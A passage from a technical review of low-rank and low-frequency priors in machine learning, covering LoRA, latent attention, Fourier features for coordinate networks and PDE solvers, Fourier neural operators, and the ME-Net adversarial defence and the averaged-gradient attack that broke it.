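Since Q(1, 1) is ¼ and Q(1, 2) is ½, any error in Q(2, 1) doubles. The inferred value is also the value of the second state, so the doubled error enters Q(2, 1) one step earlier and doubles again. Over ten steps the error grows about a thousandfold. For an episode of H steps, the learner needs on the order of 4^H samples to find a near-optimal policy.

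One stronger assumption that avoids this explosion is that the rewards and transition probabilities also have rank d. The number of samples then grows as d³(|S| + |A|)H⁵/ε², compared with |S||A|H³/ε² without any structure, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the 2,500 by 1,000 pendulum matrix and rank 7, d³(|S| + |A|) is 1.2 million and |S||A| is 2.5 million, so the extra factor of H² more than cancels the saving. Both formulas leave out constants and the low-rank one is only an upper bound, but the theory guarantees large savings only for much bigger tables or lower ranks.

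The successor measure, a related matrix, is not even approximately low-rank unless the designer changes what it records (Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2025, *Shift Before You Learn*). Many algorithms nonetheless assume that it has low rank. It records how often an agent can expect to visit each state–action pair, with later visits discounted: M = I + γP + γ²P² + …, where P holds the transition probabilities under a fixed policy. Multiplying M by any set of rewards gives that policy's action values, so an agent can reuse M when its goal changes.

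An extreme case shows why. Suppose there are 2,500 state–action pairs, every step leads to a uniformly random pair, and γ is 0.9. Then M has one singular value of 10 and 2,499 of 1, and the largest holds less than 4% of the energy. Nearly all the rest comes from the identity matrix I, which records where the agent started. If M counts visits only from the next step on, its rank is one, because the expected future visits are the same from every starting pair.

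In real tasks, the starting point affects later states for longer, so M may need to skip more initial steps. In a maze experiment by Dubail and colleagues, agents with a low-rank M reached their goals best when M skipped some initial steps. Dubail and colleagues also bound the error row by row, because a small total error can still include a large error in the one entry that determines an action.

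### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA freezes a trained weight matrix W and adds a trainable update (α/r)BA, where A and B have inner dimension r and α is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Each training step takes slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because LoRA never computes the gradient for W. One server can also hold a single copy of W and many small adapters. These savings would exist even if the ideal update had full rank.

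Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, compares full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to the adapters' limited capacity to store new information.

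Factors besides capacity also affect how well LoRA works. A rank-256 adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, although both had about 250 million parameters. In some experiments, training with large batches also raised the loss more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. This is probably because a product of two matrices trains differently from a single matrix.

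Other comparisons favour full fine-tuning more often. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several of them. On Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning both at following instructions and at continued pretraining, which exposes the model to much more new text. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at following instructions but not at continued pretraining. In another comparison, which used 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

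The Llama-2-7B experiments also found that capturing 90% of the energy in full fine-tuning's updates took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. So when LoRA succeeds, it shows that some low-rank update is good enough, but unconstrained training may find a very different update.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little

Thinking Machines found that even rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning when models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. They attribute this to how little information such training supplies. In the policy-gradient methods they used, a model writes a whole solution and receives a single score, which carries about one bit if the answer is marked only right or wrong. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each therefore supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Supervised training supplies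 far more information, about one bit per token, and a solution may have thousands of tokens.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They fixed the directions of the update in advance, using the leading singular directions of W and some random matrices, and trained only a few mixing weights shared across layers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

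Twenty-six bytes are too few to store the skills needed for arithmetic, so training must have brought out an ability that the model already had. The size of the gain may also depend partly on the choice of baseline. In a second set of results, Morris and colleagues take their baseline from another paper, which reports that the model scored 88.2% on the same problems without this training. They add that Qwen models may have seen similar examples in pretraining, and Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen to do equally well.

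The gap between tiny adapters and full fine-tuning was larger on harder problems. Across six benchmarks, the specialised model Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 55.0% with about 100,000 trained parameters and 59.5% with full fine-tuning. The success of tiny adapters is therefore mostly evidence about the pretrained model and the training signal, and provides little evidence about the complexity of mathematics.

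Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does not produce low-rank updates in the strict sense either. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same, but in the four models whose ranks they report, the updates' average rank was at least 99.2% of the maximum. A matrix with few nonzero entries can still have full rank, as the identity matrix does.

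The updates may still be approximately low-rank, because the result counts every nonzero singular value, however small. The models also store their weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding to that format can turn a small low-rank update into scattered changes with a much higher rank.

### Forgetting and intruder dimensions

Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it knew before, and a small update might cause less forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this by training BERT, an early language model, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% to 59.5%, so the model must have learned the tasks less well with LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*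 (2025) likewise reports more forgetting at higher ranks.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that low rank can also cause a particular kind of forgetting. They compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. In LoRA models, some of the strongest new vectors, which they called intruder dimensions, had low cosine similarity to every original one. This is possible even though the original vectors span the whole space, because a vector can be spread across many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

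Fully fine-tuned models and a LoRA model with a rank of 2,048 had almost no intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions caused forgetting by reducing their singular values after training. The models got much better at predicting the kind of text they were first trained on and lost little accuracy on the new task.

LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy, but some choices of learning rate and scale reversed this. In another experiment, LoRA models trained on a sequence of tasks accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to forget more than fully fine-tuned models, the opposite of the BERT result. Differences in learning rate and scale may explain the conflict, though neither experiment tests this.

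Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, offer an explanation for why full fine-tuning avoids the problem. An update creates an intruder dimension only when its largest singular value exceeds a threshold, which they estimate from the singular values of the original matrix. If the squared singular values of an update sum to 100, a rank-one update has a largest singular value of 10, while one spread evenly over 100 directions has a largest singular value of 1. The spread-out update can therefore stay below a threshold that the rank-one update exceeds.

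The formula estimated the thresholds to within a factor of two on 82% of layers. A single constant for each adapter did about as well, but finding that constant requires measuring the adapter's thresholds. The formula also predicted which layers would have intruder dimensions, with an average AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruder dimensions ranged from zero in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral. Limiting the strength of the update in each layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting the new task, so a designer can control the damage while keeping the low rank.

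### Latent attention

LoRA leaves a full-rank matrix in place, whereas the output of a purely low-rank layer UVᵀ stays the same when its input changes in a direction perpendicular to the columns of V. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* that adding a multiple of the identity matrix to such layers removes this limitation. With enough layers, the network can then approximate any continuous function.

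A rank-one matrix plus a multiple of the identity takes only one more number to specify than the rank-one matrix alone, but it can fit some matrices much better. For example, the best rank-one approximation of the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) sends (1, −1) to zero, but the matrix is exactly the identity plus a rank-one matrix of 4s. Transformers have a similar identity path around each layer, because they add the layer's input to its output.

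The best-known low-rank layers in deployed language models are in DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced in 2024. When a transformer generates text, each attention head compares the current token's query with a key for every earlier token, then mixes the corresponding values. To avoid recomputing the keys and values, the model stores them in a cache that grows with the length of the text. Latent attention instead stores one short vector per token, c = W₁h, where h is the token's representation. Other matrices rebuild every head's keys and values from c, so the maps from h to the keys and from h to the values each have rank at most the length of c.

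DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, and each head's main key and value have 128 numbers each. Caching them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. The model instead caches a latent vector of 512 numbers and a shared 64-number key for the token's position, which makes the cache 57 times smaller. Balzano and colleagues also attribute part of the model's compression to low-rank query matrices. The cache does not hold queries, so factoring those matrices saves memory elsewhere, mainly in training.

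DeepSeek reported that latent attention did at least as well overall as ordinary attention in its own comparisons. This shows that a model can learn to work with keys and values of limited rank, but not that an ordinary model's key and value maps would have a rank near 512. The designers chose that number with cache size in mind.

### The softmax bottleneck and low-rank logits

A language model's output layer also has low rank to save computation. The last hidden layer produces a vector h of d numbers, and the score, or logit, of each possible next token is the dot product of h with that token's weight vector. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If we list contexts as rows and tokens as columns, the matrix of logits has rank at most d. In the smallest GPT-2 model, d is 768 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

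Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the matrix's rank by at most one. If the rank of a language's true log-probability matrix is more than one above the highest rank the model's logits can have, the model cannot reproduce those probabilities exactly, however long it trains. Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2017. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if a network's output matrix has rank r, its outputs lie in a flat set of at most r dimensions.

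In a model with d = 1, the limit can prevent a token from ever being the single most likely choice. Suppose three tokens have weights of −1, 0 and 1. The third has the highest logit whenever h is positive, and the first does whenever h is negative, so the second never has the highest logit on its own. Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and it is hard to say how much the bottleneck harms them. Most long contexts occur only once, so nobody can observe the true probabilities.

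The limit d is a design choice, so a logit matrix of rank d is not evidence about language. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied larger matrices that pair many prompts with many possible responses, and found low approximate rank in a wide range of models. The output layer alone does not force these matrices to have low rank, because the network processes each prompt and response together through all its nonlinear layers.

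They also tested whether the approximation preserved behaviour. By combining a model's logits for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, they could generate a response to a different prompt. This is stronger evidence than the share of energy the approximation captures, for the same reason that the low-rank policies were a better test than the rank of Q. Adding a constant to all the logits for one context doesn't change the softmax output, just as the average value of a state doesn't affect which action an agent chooses. A large constant could therefore make a logit matrix look low-rank without affecting any prediction. Even with that constant removed, the finding is about trained models, so the structure could come from language or from gradient descent's bias toward low rank.

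## Where a preference for low frequencies holds and where it does not

A preference for low function frequencies helps when the correct output changes slowly as the input changes. A preference for low input frequencies helps when the slowly varying part of the input contains what the task needs. Evidence that one preference helps doesn't show that the other does.

### Fine detail in coordinate networks

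A coordinate network stores a single picture or scene. It takes a position as input and outputs the colour or density there, so fine detail in the picture requires high function frequency. A finely striped shirt has high input frequency for an image classifier, but a coordinate network has to change its output quickly as the position moves across the stripes. Ordinary networks learn such functions very slowly because of spectral bias, so their pictures come out blurred.

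Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, encoded each position v as a set of waves before passing it to the network:

γ(v) = [cos(2πBv), sin(2πBv)].

Each row of the matrix B sets the frequency and direction of one wave. The matrix had 256 rows, and every entry was drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

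The value of σ controls the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the network can learn in a reasonable time. The similarity of two encoded positions a distance d apart averages exp(−2π²σ²d²), where 1 means identical. For positions 0.05 apart, it is 0.95 when σ is 1 and 0.007 when σ is 10. When σ is 1, a weight change that corrects one position also shifts the other, so the network is slow to learn different colours for them. When σ is 10, it can learn the two colours almost independently.

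If the bandwidth is too low, the network underfits because it learns detail too slowly. Too high a bandwidth lets it fit any noise in the training points and oscillate between them. For example, if 32 samples lie 1/32 apart, waves with 3 and 35 cycles have the same value at every sample, so which wave the network fits depends on its prior. When Tancik and colleagues increased the weight on high frequencies in a test with 32 training points, the training error kept falling, but the error on the points in between fell and then rose.

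They also found that σ matters much more than the shape of the distribution, and that training does not find a good value for it. When they let gradient descent adjust the frequencies, it hardly changed them, so they chose σ for each task using held-out examples. The table gives the resulting picture quality in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is a tenth as large.

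| Task | Raw positions | Random Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.3 | 25.6 |
| Images of text | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| 3D brain scans (MRI) | 26.1 | 34.5 |
| New views of a 3D scene | 22.4 | 25.5 |

For the two image tasks, the network trained on a quarter of the pixels and predicted the rest. Fourier features cut the error about fourfold on natural images and about 16-fold on text, where one would expect a larger gain because letters have sharp edges.

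### Differential equations

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a coordinate network that represents the solution of a differential equation. Training penalises the residual (the amount by which the network's output violates the equation) and any errors in the starting and boundary conditions. Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020), in *When and why PINNs fail to train*, extended neural tangent kernel theory to PINNs and found that they have spectral bias and that the parts of their loss shrink at very different rates.

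A loss based on the residual of a differential equation partly counteracts the network's bias toward low frequencies. In the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = f, an error of a sin(2πkx) in the solution u produces a residual of (2πk)²a sin(2πkx). An error with 20 cycles therefore counts 160,000 times as much in the squared residual as an equally large error with one cycle. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025) notes that this weighting may speed up the learning of high frequencies. However, *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) warns that training can stall when the loss heavily weights frequencies that the network learns slowly. The residual may then be small while the solution is still badly wrong in some range of frequencies.

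A network with a small overall error can also be badly wrong about quantities that engineers care about, such as heat flow or mechanical strain, which can depend on the slope of the solution. Suppose the solution is sin(2πx) + 0.05 sin(40πx) and the network learns only the first wave. Its relative error is 5%, but it misses half of the variance of the slope because the two waves are equally steep.

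*Iterative Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-enhanced Features* (2025) reports that every baseline method clearly failed on a high-frequency Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves. The paper's method adds random Fourier features, and training did not converge without them. According to *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), spectral bias comes from optimisation rather than from a limit on what the network can express, which explains why changing the input encoding can help so much.

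Fourier features do not help with every equation. Rai (2026), in *When Does Frequency Decomposition Benefit Physics-Informed Neural Networks?*, built a network that uses a learned gate to mix a branch for smooth functions with a branch for oscillating ones. On a wave with several frequencies, this cut the relative error by up to 59.2% compared with simpler versions of the network. On smoother equations it helped little, and on a simple wave equation it did much worse than an equal mix of the two branches. Rai trained each network only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

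A designer can sometimes work out the bandwidth from the equation. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) proposes matching the starting frequencies to the spectrum of the equation's differential operator. This prior is better founded than a general preference for smoothness because it uses knowledge of the particular problem.

### Value functions

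In reinforcement learning, function frequency describes how fast the expected total reward changes with the agent's state. Smooth rewards do not guarantee a smooth value function. Consider a hypothetical agent at position x on a circle of length 1. Its reward is cos(2πx), and each step doubles its position, wrapping around the circle. Its value function is

V(x) = Σ γᵗ cos(2π·2ᵗx).

Each further step into the future doubles small differences in the starting position, which doubles the frequency. The share of the variance of the value function V at frequencies above 12 is 43% with a discount factor γ of 0.9, but 0.4% with a γ of 0.5.

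Random disturbances make the value function smoother because the expected reward averages over them. If each move also shifts the agent by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, the share above frequency 12 falls below 0.01% even when γ is 0.9. A preference for smooth value functions therefore suits noisy or short-horizon problems better than precise, long-horizon ones in which small differences grow.

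### The Fourier neural operator

A PINN needs retraining for each new starting condition. A neural operator avoids this by learning a map from one whole field to another, such as from the current state of a fluid to a later one. The relevant frequencies are those of a field across its grid, so they correspond to the input frequencies of an image, not the function frequencies of a coordinate network.

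*Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Fourier neural operator (FNO), in which each point of the field holds several numbers, called channels.

1. Apply the Fourier transform to every channel.
2. Keep the lowest K frequencies, or modes, and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining mode by its own learned matrix, which mixes the channels.
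4. Transform back to the grid.
5. Add a second path, which mixes the channels at each grid point separately, and apply a nonlinear function to the sum.

Li and colleagues kept 12 modes in each direction, which they found sufficient for all their tasks. On a turbulent flow problem, their network's error was 30% lower than that of earlier learned methods. On a 256 by 256 grid, the network took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a conventional solver.

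The first four steps impose a hard low-frequency constraint. In one dimension with a single channel, they also impose low rank. Keeping waves 0 to 12 limits the rank to 25, however fine the grid, because wave 0 is constant and each of the other 12 has a sine and a cosine part.

The field sin(2πx) + 0.5 sin(40πx) is the sum of a wave with 1 cycle and variance 0.5 and a wave with 20 cycles and variance 0.125. Keeping only modes up to 12 removes the second wave, and with it 20% of the total variance, regardless of what the learned matrices contain.

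The nonlinear function can create high frequencies, but it cannot recover the lost wave from the slow one. Applying a ReLU to sin(2πx) gives an output that includes a wave with 20 cycles and an amplitude of about 0.0016, and this amplitude would be the same if the original fast wave had been twice as strong. Only the second path, which skips the Fourier transform, can pass on information about the fast wave. *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations* (2026) notes that high frequencies still tend to be weakened in FNO predictions in practice.

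### Aliasing on new grids

An FNO's weights apply to waves rather than grid points, so the same network can run on any evenly spaced grid. Li and colleagues trained one on a coarse grid and applied it directly to a finer one, which they called zero-shot super-resolution. More recent work casts doubt on how reliable this is.

A grid with r points per unit length can represent frequencies only up to r/2. Aliasing makes higher frequencies appear as lower ones. For example, on a grid with 16 points per unit length, sin(40πx), which has 20 cycles per unit length, takes the same values as sin(8πx), which has 4. A model trained on these values learns the behaviour of the 4-cycle wave instead of the 20-cycle one.

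In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested FNOs on flow through porous material, the Burgers equation and the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. In one experiment they removed all frequencies above 8 from the data, trained on a 16 by 16 grid and tested on finer ones. The data on the finer grids contained no new detail, but the predictions had false energy above frequency 8. The networks also failed when the grid stayed the same and the data contained new frequencies. On Navier–Stokes, the loss varied about tenfold between grids.

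Two proposed remedies did not solve the problem. Adding the governing equation to the loss made predictions worse, and giving it more weight made them worse still. Models limited to a fixed range of frequencies avoided aliasing but could not predict anything above that range. Training on several resolutions at once worked much better, even when most of the examples were low-resolution ones, which take less compute to generate. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), a practical guide, still presents zero-shot super-resolution as a feature of FNOs, but advises careful tuning to limit aliasing.

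Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that no method can succeed without an assumption about the outputs. They construct maps that agree at every point of the coarse training grid but differ in between. If the inputs have magnitude 1 everywhere and the test grid is four times as fine, every method has a mean squared error of at least 0.19 on some map, however many training examples it gets. All of these maps have rank one, so assuming low rank does not help.

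Smoothness limits how much the error can grow on a finer grid. Suppose the true outputs at points a distance d apart differ by at most cdᵅ, for fixed positive c and α, and the model's outputs obey a similar limit. Subedi and Tewari show that the error on the fine grid is then at most the error on the coarse grid plus a term that depends on the gaps between grid points. Solutions of many diffusion and steady-state equations are this smooth, and for these equations a preference for smooth outputs makes super-resolution possible.

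### Turbulence

Turbulent flow is a harder case because large eddies keep passing energy to smaller ones, so the flow has structure at many scales. *Benchmarking Long Roll-outs of Auto-regressive Neural Operators for the Compressible Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) compares an FNO with another model, DPOT, on long forecasts in which each prediction becomes the next input. Both models' forecasts had too little energy at high frequencies, but DPOT's shortfall was smaller, possibly because it encodes small patches of the field before applying a Fourier transform.

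Removing modes can blur predictions, and so can the usual squared-error loss, as Oommen, Khodakarami and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models*. Suppose a model can predict that a flow contains the wave 0.5 sin(40πx) but not where its peaks are. Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of 0.125. Including it with the right amplitude but in a random position gives 0.25 on average, so training favors the blurred prediction without the wave.

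Oommen and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which does not cut off any frequencies, to sharpen images of an air jet. They then added adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish predictions from real images and the first learns to make that harder. This reduced the error in the energy spectrum from 0.160 to 0.011 but raised the error in the images themselves from 0.054 to 0.066. The network had added roughly the right amount of fine detail, but partly in the wrong places. This helps someone studying the statistics of a flow, but not someone who needs the density at a particular point.

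In *Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) correct a trained operator's output in repeated steps, with a growing penalty on high-frequency errors. This lowered the error on turbulent flow by up to 56%. On the Active Matter benchmark, the high-frequency error fell to about 2% of the original operator's and the low-frequency error to about a third. A network's first guess can therefore favor low frequencies as long as later steps can correct it.

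### When the target fades

Some reported spectral bias may come from how researchers measure error. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained five models to map a forcing f to the solution u of −u″ = f. Solving this equation greatly weakens high frequencies, so the correct solutions contain little fine detail.

In dense networks, which have no built-in Fourier structure, the remaining error was nearly the same size at all but the lowest frequencies, and training reduced it at the same rate at every frequency. Suppose the error is 0.001 at every frequency and the solution's component at frequency k has amplitude 1/k². The relative error is then 0.1% at k = 1, 10% at k = 10 and more than 100% from k = 32 onwards. The network looks biased against high frequencies even though it learns them as fast as low ones. The usual kernel explanation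 does not apply, because each eigenvector of the kernel mixes many frequencies.

The training data also mattered. When the forcings contained all frequencies equally, a deep linear network learned the map to machine precision. When the forcings were smooth, the same network still had some error because the data rarely included strong high frequencies. A model with only 32 waves never learned the others with either kind of forcing. More varied data would therefore help the network trained on smooth forcings, but not the 32-wave model.

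### Low-frequency shortcuts in images

Image classification raises a separate question about input frequency. In the CLIP experiments, low frequencies alone preserved most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10, which might suggest that they carry the meaning of an image. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared CIFAR-10, which shows everyday objects with recognisable shapes, with tasks that depend more on texture, including classifying tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces.

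They split each image with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and grouped the coefficients into diagonals from the lowest frequency to the highest. They removed some diagonals from both the training and the test images and trained a new network each time, with three random seeds. In a separate test, they removed one diagonal at a time from the test images to see which ones a trained network relied on.

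On the texture tasks, networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, but removing these frequencies before training made the networks more accurate. Şirin and colleagues call this reliance a low-frequency shortcut. The networks had learned from features such as shading and camera effects, although finer detail predicted the classes better. The table shows where the effect held and where it did not.

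| Test | Change in accuracy after removing the lowest frequencies |
|---|---|
| Texture tasks | Up to 10% higher |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% higher |
| Texture tasks, with fog added to test images | Up to 40% higher |
| Photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds | Up to 8% higher |
| Galaxies and satellite images | About 1% lower |
| Fabrics, with vision transformers | Lower |
| Ground surfaces, with pretrained CLIP | Much lower |

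The gain on CIFAR-10 only slightly exceeded the 0.3% variation between runs. The 40% gain is a special case because fog mostly alters the low frequencies that the researchers had removed.

On images of ground surfaces, a ResNet-50 averaged over six training settings scored 69.0% with the images unaltered, 76.0% without the first diagonal and 76.8% without the first four. The first diagonal holds a single coefficient per colour channel, proportional to the channel's average across the image. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the overall colour and brightness. A low-pass filter would have kept this information and discarded the texture.

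On tissue samples, the same method raised a ResNet-50 from 84% to 88%. Hibou-L, which has more than ten times as many parameters and was pretrained on tissue images, reached 90%. Large-scale pretraining can evidently overcome the shortcut, but a small change to the input gives much of the same benefit.

Removing high or middle frequencies had little effect on accuracy, so the study does not show that a texture's meaning lies in the highest frequencies. For fabrics, ResNet-50 did best with 17 of the 447 diagonals removed, which leaves most of the lower half of the spectrum in place. The results support a filter that removes the very lowest frequencies and perhaps the very highest, with cutoffs chosen for each task.

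The claim that low frequencies carry the meaning of an image is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but wrong for several texture tasks. Whether it holds also depends on the network, since removing the same frequencies helped a ResNet-50 on fabrics but harmed vision transformers.

The frequencies in the input also don't determine what a network's later layers represent. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) used a linear formula to predict the share of an image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands from the activations of CLIP and DINOv2, another pretrained vision model. Predictions were worst from the first layer's activations, best from the middle layers and somewhat worse again from the output. Examining only the output would therefore underestimate how much frequency information was available in the middle layers, though the test cannot show whether the network used it.

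## Do low-rank priors protect against adversarial attack?

A low-rank prior on images could protect a classifier if clean images are approximately low-rank and attacks are not, because rebuilding each image as a low-rank matrix should then remove the attack. A low-rank prior on the weights might also help, because changes to a layer's input in the directions it discards don't affect its output.

### How low-rank are images?

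A greyscale image is a matrix of pixel values, and a colour image becomes one if you place its red, green and blue channels side by side. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) computed the singular values of the images in four standard datasets. At a 90% threshold, about 90% of CIFAR-10 images had an approximate rank below 5, out of a possible 32, and about 90% of Tiny-ImageNet images had an approximate rank below 10, out of a possible 64.

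Much of this low rank comes from overall brightness and colour. CIFAR-10 pixel values average about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Replacing every pixel with its image's average colour produces flat images that have rank one and still hold at least 78% of the total energy. Reaching 90% then requires keeping only about half of the remaining energy, even though that remainder contains all the shapes and textures.

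The usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 0.031. Even if the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount, the change has only about 0.3% of an average image's energy. Keeping only 90% of the image's energy discards about 30 times as much energy as the attack contains, but the attack may still survive.

An adversarial perturbation can survive a low-rank filter because an attacker can concentrate it in a few singular directions, whereas random noise spreads across many. Adding or subtracting 8/255 at random at each pixel of a 32 by 32 greyscale image produces noise whose largest singular value is typically about 0.36. A checkerboard made of the same two values has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is 1.0. A filter that drops singular values below 0.5 would delete the noise but leave the checkerboard unchanged.

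### How ME-Net works

ME-Net comes from the MIT group that also proposed structured value-based planning, and both methods hide some entries of a matrix and fill them in.

1. Make ten copies of each training image and set a random selection of pixels to zero in each copy.
2. Rebuild every copy by matrix completion, usually by minimising the nuclear norm.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the rebuilt images.
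4. For each test image, delete pixels at random once, rebuild the image and classify the result.

Yang and colleagues reasoned that random deletion would break up an attack's carefully arranged pattern, while the low-rank reconstruction would restore the object in the picture. They cite theorems that guarantee approximate recovery of a low-rank matrix from incomplete, noisy entries. But those theorems usually assume that the errors are independent and average to zero, and an attacker's changes meet neither condition. When ME-Net deletes random pixels from an attacked image, the guarantee is for recovering the attacked image, not the original.

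The published results on CIFAR-10 were nonetheless impressive. The next table gives accuracy against an attacker who knows the network and the defence. The attack took 100 gradient steps against image smoothing and 1,000 against the other defences. In adversarial training, the standard defence, the designer attacks the network throughout training and trains it on the attacked images.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
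|---|---|
| Smoothing each image (total variation minimisation) | 0.4% |
| ME-Net | 40.8% |
| Adversarial training | 45.0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% |

ME-Net also raised accuracy on clean images from 93.4% to 94.9%. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs with especially low rank, it improved on adversarial training by 23 points, compared with about 8 on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the lower rank, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

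They also designed two attacks specifically against ME-Net. One, which changed the image only along its leading singular directions, left accuracy at 64.9%, and the other left it at 41.5%. Both did less damage than the general attack, which left accuracy at 40.8%. An attack tailored to a defence should do more damage than a general one, so these results suggested that a better attack might exist.

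### The attack that ME-Net missed

ME-Net was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. Their attack needed the gradient of the whole defence, which two of its parts make hard to compute. One is the reconstruction step, which has no usable gradient. The standard remedy is to run the step normally in the forward pass but compute gradients as if it returned its input unchanged. Yang and colleagues had already done this in their own tests.

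They had not properly accounted for the random deletions. Each set of deleted pixels gives a different gradient, and the next test will delete different pixels. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is normally distributed across possible deletions, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A gradient from a single set of deletions then has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the average of 40 does 90% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at every step of the attack, again with a limit of 8/255.

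| ME-Net version | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40% robust accuracy, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak to produce the changes that would harm the network most.

These figures are for a version of ME-Net that rebuilds images by discarding small singular values. The 52.8% in the original paper came from the nuclear norm version, which is much slower. The averaged attack reduced that version's accuracy to 13% when it had standard training. Tramèr and colleagues did not test it with adversarial training, which would have taken about ten years of processor time.

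Their most damaging finding is that, on CIFAR-10, the version of the reconstruction that discards small singular values returned roughly the masked image, with the deleted pixels still missing. The low-rank step therefore had very little effect, and the defence amounted to random pixel deletion, which Yang and colleagues had called "almost certain to fail" on its own.

Some of the remaining robustness evidently came from training the network on damaged images. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, while an ordinary classifier's falls to zero. To find out whether low rank contributed, someone would need to train a second network on images whose deleted pixels had not been reconstructed.

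Adversarial training has meanwhile improved a lot. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the same limit of 8/255. Their gains came from larger networks and synthetic training images, without assuming low rank. But adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unattacked images. In the ME-Net experiments, this accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.4% on CIFAR-10.

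### Are attacks themselves low-rank?

ME-Net assumes that attacks lack the low-rank structure of images. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that attacks are low-rank too. Close to an image x, a network's class scores change almost linearly, so f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where the matrix J has one row per class. Let m be the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and let w be the runner-up's row of J minus the correct class's row. The label changes once w·δ reaches m, and the shortest change that achieves this is

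δ = m w/‖w‖².

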